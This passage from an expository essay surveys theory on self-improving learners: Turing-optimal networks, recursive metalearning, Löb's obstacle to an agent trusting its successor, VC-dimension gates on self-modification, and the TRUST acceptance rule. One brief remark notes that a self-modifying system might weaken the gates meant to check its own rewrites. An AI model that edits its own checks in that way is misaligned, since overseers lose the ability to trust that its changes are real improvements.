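Goel and colleagues therefore compare a learner with other learners instead of with the best possible classifier. The weights of a large model may fill terabytes, while the source code of a learning algorithm takes up kilobytes, so there are far fewer learning algorithms to compete with. Let ℬ be a set of rival learning algorithms. A rival *B* receives a dataset *Z* of *m* examples, each with *d* bits of input. The learner *A* receives *Z* and a further dataset *Z*′. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

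error of *A*(*Z*, *Z*′) ≤ lowest error of any *B*(*Z*) + ε

The learner must run in polynomial time, and the size of *Z*′ may grow only polynomially with *d*, *m*, 1/ε and 1/δ. A learner is Turing-optimal if, for all constants *s* and *k*, it meets this standard when compared with the class of all Turing machines that have at most *s* states and take at most (2*dm*)ᵏ steps.

Goel and colleagues proved that a Turing-optimal learner can PAC-learn any kind of problem that some learning algorithm can PAC-learn. This class of tasks is unusually wide, and it is exactly defined. Exhaustive search is already Turing-optimal. It runs every machine with *s* states on the training data and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, much as Levin search would. The new result was a proof that a fairly simple neural network is also Turing-optimal.

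### A network that finds its own algorithm

The network has three parts:

- A memory layer holds the training examples, one per row. Its weights start at zero, and a single pass of gradient descent writes each example into its row.
- A filter reads a 3 × 3 patch of a grid and computes a new value for the cell in the middle. The same filter works at every position, which makes the network convolutional, and in every layer, which makes it recurrent.
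- An output layer adds up the results to give one prediction.

A Turing machine changes its tape only where its head is, and then moves the head by at most one cell. A filter that sees a cell and its neighbours can therefore carry out one step of the machine, wherever the head is. A thousand layers that share this filter can carry out about a thousand steps. The network may have trillions of nodes, but the number of weights in the filter depends only on *s*.

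The filter's weights are random, and training never changes them. If the network does badly, the procedure starts again with new ones. For a fixed *s*, each attempt has a fixed chance of producing a filter that runs any given machine. With enough restarts and a validation set, the procedure will probably find a filter that does as well as the best rival. Gradient descent only memorises the data, so the learning algorithm comes entirely from random trial and error.

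Parity shows why this is worth having. A parity rule labels a string of bits odd or even by counting the ones in certain positions. A two-layer network can represent any parity rule, but gradient descent struggles to find it. Row reduction, a short algorithm, finds it easily by treating each example as an equation. Suppose there are three positions, and let *x*, *y* and *z* be 1 if the first, second and third positions count and 0 if they don't. If 110 is labeled odd, then *x* + *y* is odd. If 011 is labeled even, then *y* + *z* is even. If 001 is labeled odd, then *z* is 1, so *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. For *d* positions, a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough. Because row reduction is a short program, the network of Goel and colleagues can find it, and theirs was the first architecture that provably discovers an efficient parity learner in polynomial time.

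In a related 2020 result, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that a network's starting weights can be set so that ordinary training makes it imitate any given circuit, including one that carries out a learning algorithm. A circuit has no loops, so its size grows with the algorithm's running time, and random weights would have almost no chance of forming it. People therefore have to build the algorithm into the network. Goel and colleagues build in only a machine that can run any short algorithm, though that machine also took careful human design.

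The method needs too many restarts to be useful in practice, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Their main theorem shows that, for a machine with *s* states, each attempt has at least a one in *s* to the power of *cs*² chance of success, for some constant *c*. A corollary uses the smaller exponent *cs*. If *c* were 1, finding a machine with ten states could take 10¹⁰⁰ attempts by the theorem and 10¹⁰ by the corollary. With twenty states, the corollary's figure rises to about 10²⁶.

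A better network could not remove this problem in general. A rival learner might have a secret key written into its code that lets it predict the output of a cipher. A learner that matched every such rival in time polynomial in *s* would break the cipher. If one-way functions exist, the time needed to match longer learners must therefore grow faster than any polynomial, unless the theorem covers fewer tasks.

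The network also starts from scratch on every task. After finding row reduction for one parity problem, it would have to find the method again for the next, and what it found may work only on that first problem. Goel and colleagues sketch a remedy, similar to Baxter's environment, of trying many random filters on several tasks and keeping the one that does best on average. They left this to future work.

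### Beliefs that help with further learning

Keeping one good filter would still be only a single improvement. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition of a stronger property she calls recursive metalearning. It applies to agents that can run programs of their choice and learn from the results, and so form beliefs about computations as well as the outside world.

Let *H* be the set of hypotheses an agent can learn, and *C*(*h*) the complexity of the hypothesis *h*. A hypothesis can leave many details open. Each *h* therefore comes with a prior over more specific hypotheses that agree with it, and the agent can write this prior down as a program. Let *h*⁺ be the hypothesis that the prior written in that program is correct. The agent is a recursive metalearner if it meets two conditions:

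1. Whenever a hypothesis in *H* is true, the agent's regret is low, though it may be higher for more complex hypotheses. Regret is how much worse the agent does than one that knew the hypothesis from the start.
2. For every *h* in *H*, *h*⁺ is also in *H*, and *C*(*h*⁺) ≤ *f*(*C*(*h*)) for some slowly growing function *f*, such as a polynomial.

An agent that can learn a true belief must also be able to learn to use it in further learning, and this must not be much harder than learning the belief itself. Suppose that, for a certain family of programs, the output depends only on whether the input is even. An agent that knows this can run a new program from the family twice, on one even and one odd input, and then predict its output on any other input. An agent that knew the rule but still tested each new program on hundreds of inputs would not have learned to use the rule to learn faster.

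This comes closer to compounding than Baxter's definition, because *h*⁺ is itself a hypothesis to which the second condition applies. But a polynomial may allow too much growth over a long chain. If *f* squares the complexity, three steps can lead from a hypothesis of 20 bits to one of more than 25 billion, compared with at most 50 if each step adds no more than 10 bits. Kosoy's proposal is also a definition, not yet a theorem about any agent. It doesn't specify how low the regret must be, and nobody has shown that a practical agent can meet both conditions.

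### Why an agent might not trust its successor

Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that any program can have access to its own full description, as a Gödel machine does. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to construct programs that simulate and rewrite themselves, and proved them equivalent to Gödel machines. Deciding whether a rewrite is safe is harder than constructing such programs.

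Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits how far proofs can help. Let *T* be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* can already prove *P*. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why this is an obstacle for self-modifying agents. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it can't find all those proofs itself. It would have to prove in *T* that any action *T* proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof, so the agent cannot approve a successor that follows the same rule.

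An agent that reasons in a formal system *T* can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if *T* proves that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor can approve only a successor whose system is weaker still. If the agent starts with a hundred systems stacked above basic arithmetic, it can approve a hundred rewrites before it has to stop.

Simply programming the agent to trust itself can go wrong in another way. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that has to make sure a button gets pressed at some point. Each day, the machine proves that its successor will get the button pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

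Fallenstein found a way to avoid running out of systems, using an endless sequence of formal systems in which each proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than truth, but it is enough for claims such as "this program never deletes its backup". If such a claim were false, a finite run of the program would show it, and any system that includes arithmetic could verify that run. A consistent system therefore never proves a false claim of this kind. It can, however, prove a false claim that something will eventually happen, such as the button being pressed. So this method can support a promise that rewrites will do no harm, but not that the system will keep improving.

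The obstacle also applies only to some rewrites. A Gödel machine can still prove that a particular rewrite, such as a faster sorting routine, is useful by working out what the new code does. The obstacle arises when the new code will act on proofs that the old code can't foresee, as a better improver would.

Proving things about the outside world is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It can't start with a list of all possible worlds and rule out the wrong ones, as theoretical ideal learners do. It would have to rely on assumptions about the world that it knows are incomplete to prove that its rewrites are useful.

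### When self-modification destroys learning

Systems that test their rewrites avoid Löb's theorem but risk overfitting. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on its data. Each change looks reasonable, but a polynomial of degree *d* can give any pattern of labels to *d* + 1 points. Eventually the learner can fit any data perfectly, even pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new numbers correctly.

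The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps its PAC guarantee for every data distribution if and only if the set of all hypotheses its way of modifying itself could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Changing only the training method doesn't change this set, so it can't restore the guarantee once the set's VC dimension is infinite.

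A system that grows without limit can still learn despite this theorem, which applies only when a single number of examples must be enough for every target. Singhal and colleagues state a bound that works for programs of any length, because the number of examples rises with the length of the correct program. A learner that tries short programs first can therefore keep learning without a cap, though it can't know in advance how much data it will need.

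Where a cap is acceptable, Wang and colleagues offer a simple rule with two gates. A change passes only if:

- the measured error on the validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ;
- the new hypotheses belong to a family that someone fixed before seeing the validation set, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

Here ε is the largest gap between measured and true error for any member of the family. The old and new measurements may each be off by up to ε, so a measured fall of 2ε + τ means a true fall of at least τ. If the true error starts at 40%, the lowest in the family is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 30 changes.

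Because ε applies to every program in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation set any number of times. In the earlier example, the 140,000 examples could be used to test an unlimited series of rewrites among programs of 1,000 bits, but the guarantee would hold only if each accepted rewrite lowered the measured error by more than ten points. Confirming smaller gains would require more data. The examples must also be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds if the system starts working on different tasks.

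A self-modifying system might also weaken the gates. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot change them or if every new version of them keeps the cap. Wang and colleagues leave open how to ensure this. Lenat had already encountered the same problem with Eurisko.

### Accepting changes over many rounds

Most practical systems have a few hundred validation examples, far too few for such strict gates. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let a language model revise its scaffold for 30 rounds on question-answering and programming tasks, with 200 validation examples, and checked the accepted changes on separate test data. Under a greedy rule, which keeps every change that raises the validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were no real improvement. Under their own rule, TRUST, the figure was 2.78%.

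TRUST treats each test as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, grows when the new version does better than the old one on an example, and shrinks when it does worse. If the new version is actually worse by more than a tolerated margin, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

TRUST accepts a change if the stake reaches a threshold that depends on how many changes it has already accepted. With Gao and colleagues' settings, the threshold starts at 100 and falls to 20 after four accepted changes, because one mistake would then be a smaller share of all accepted changes. A language model also lowers the threshold for changes that look promising and raises it for others, without affecting the guarantee.

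The guarantee is modest, since with these settings it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by ten points or more. It also depends on an assumed limit on how much reusing the same examples inflates the scores of new versions, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right limit from data. The experimental results were much better than the guarantee requires.

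Avoiding bad changes raised the final scores only slightly. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, compared with 23.6 for the greedy rule, which finished ahead in two of the six combinations of model and task. Thirty rounds may be too few for the greedy rule's mistakes to add up. Excessive caution did far more damage. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the rule from Wu and colleagues, which limits the chance of accepting even one bad change. One version accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs. A system that keeps producing improvements can therefore stall because its evaluator has too little data to recognise them.

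### The missing theorem

A full theory would combine these results. Let *Q* be an environment of tasks in Baxter's sense, and let the rivals be all learners of at most *s* bits that take at most *t* steps. The missing theorem would say that there is a short seed program with the following properties. For every environment *Q* in a stated class, with probability at least 1 − δ, and after *n* tasks from *Q*:

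1. On a new task from *Q*, the current learner's error is at most ε higher than that of the best rival.
2. The examples and computing time used so far are at most polynomial in *n*, *s*, *t*, 1/ε and 1/δ, with small, known constants.
3. The cost of learning a new task falls as *n* grows, and so does the cost of finding the next improvement to the learner.
4. Every accepted rewrite preserves these guarantees, including any rewrite of the rule for accepting rewrites.
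5. The guarantees hold however often the system has used its evaluator.

| Property | Closest result so far | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the best short learner | Goel and colleagues | a cost that stays manageable as *s* grows |
| Usable bounds on data and computing time | Singhal and colleagues | a bound on the number of programs to try |
| Faster later learning | Baxter, for examples | savings in computing time, and gains that build on one another |
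| Trust in rewritten code | Fallenstein's sequence of systems | claims about lasting progress or the outside world |
| Repeated use of the evaluator | Wang and colleagues | gates that the system can safely rewrite |

If one-way functions exist, the first two properties cannot both hold for every environment, because some rivals may contain secret keys. The stated class must contain only environments in which good learners are easier to find than arbitrary programs of the same length. Schmidhuber's calculation with fifty tasks in a row suggests one such condition, which is that a chain of learners must connect the seed to the target, with each learner differing from the last by at most *g* bits and doing measurably better on the tasks available at that point.

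As in that calculation, a 1,000-bit learner with *g* = 20 would take only 50 links, each with about a million candidates. Evaluation then becomes the more demanding part. If all the links lower the same error rate, they can lower it by at most two percentage points each on average. To be sure of detecting a gain that small, the evaluator has to measure every candidate's error to within one point. By the same formula, that takes about 115,000 fresh examples per link, or nearly six million in all.

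These sums are easy if we assume that the chain exists. No one has yet proved that an environment rich enough to count as general contains such a chain, or that a learner could follow it without a teacher to order the tasks.
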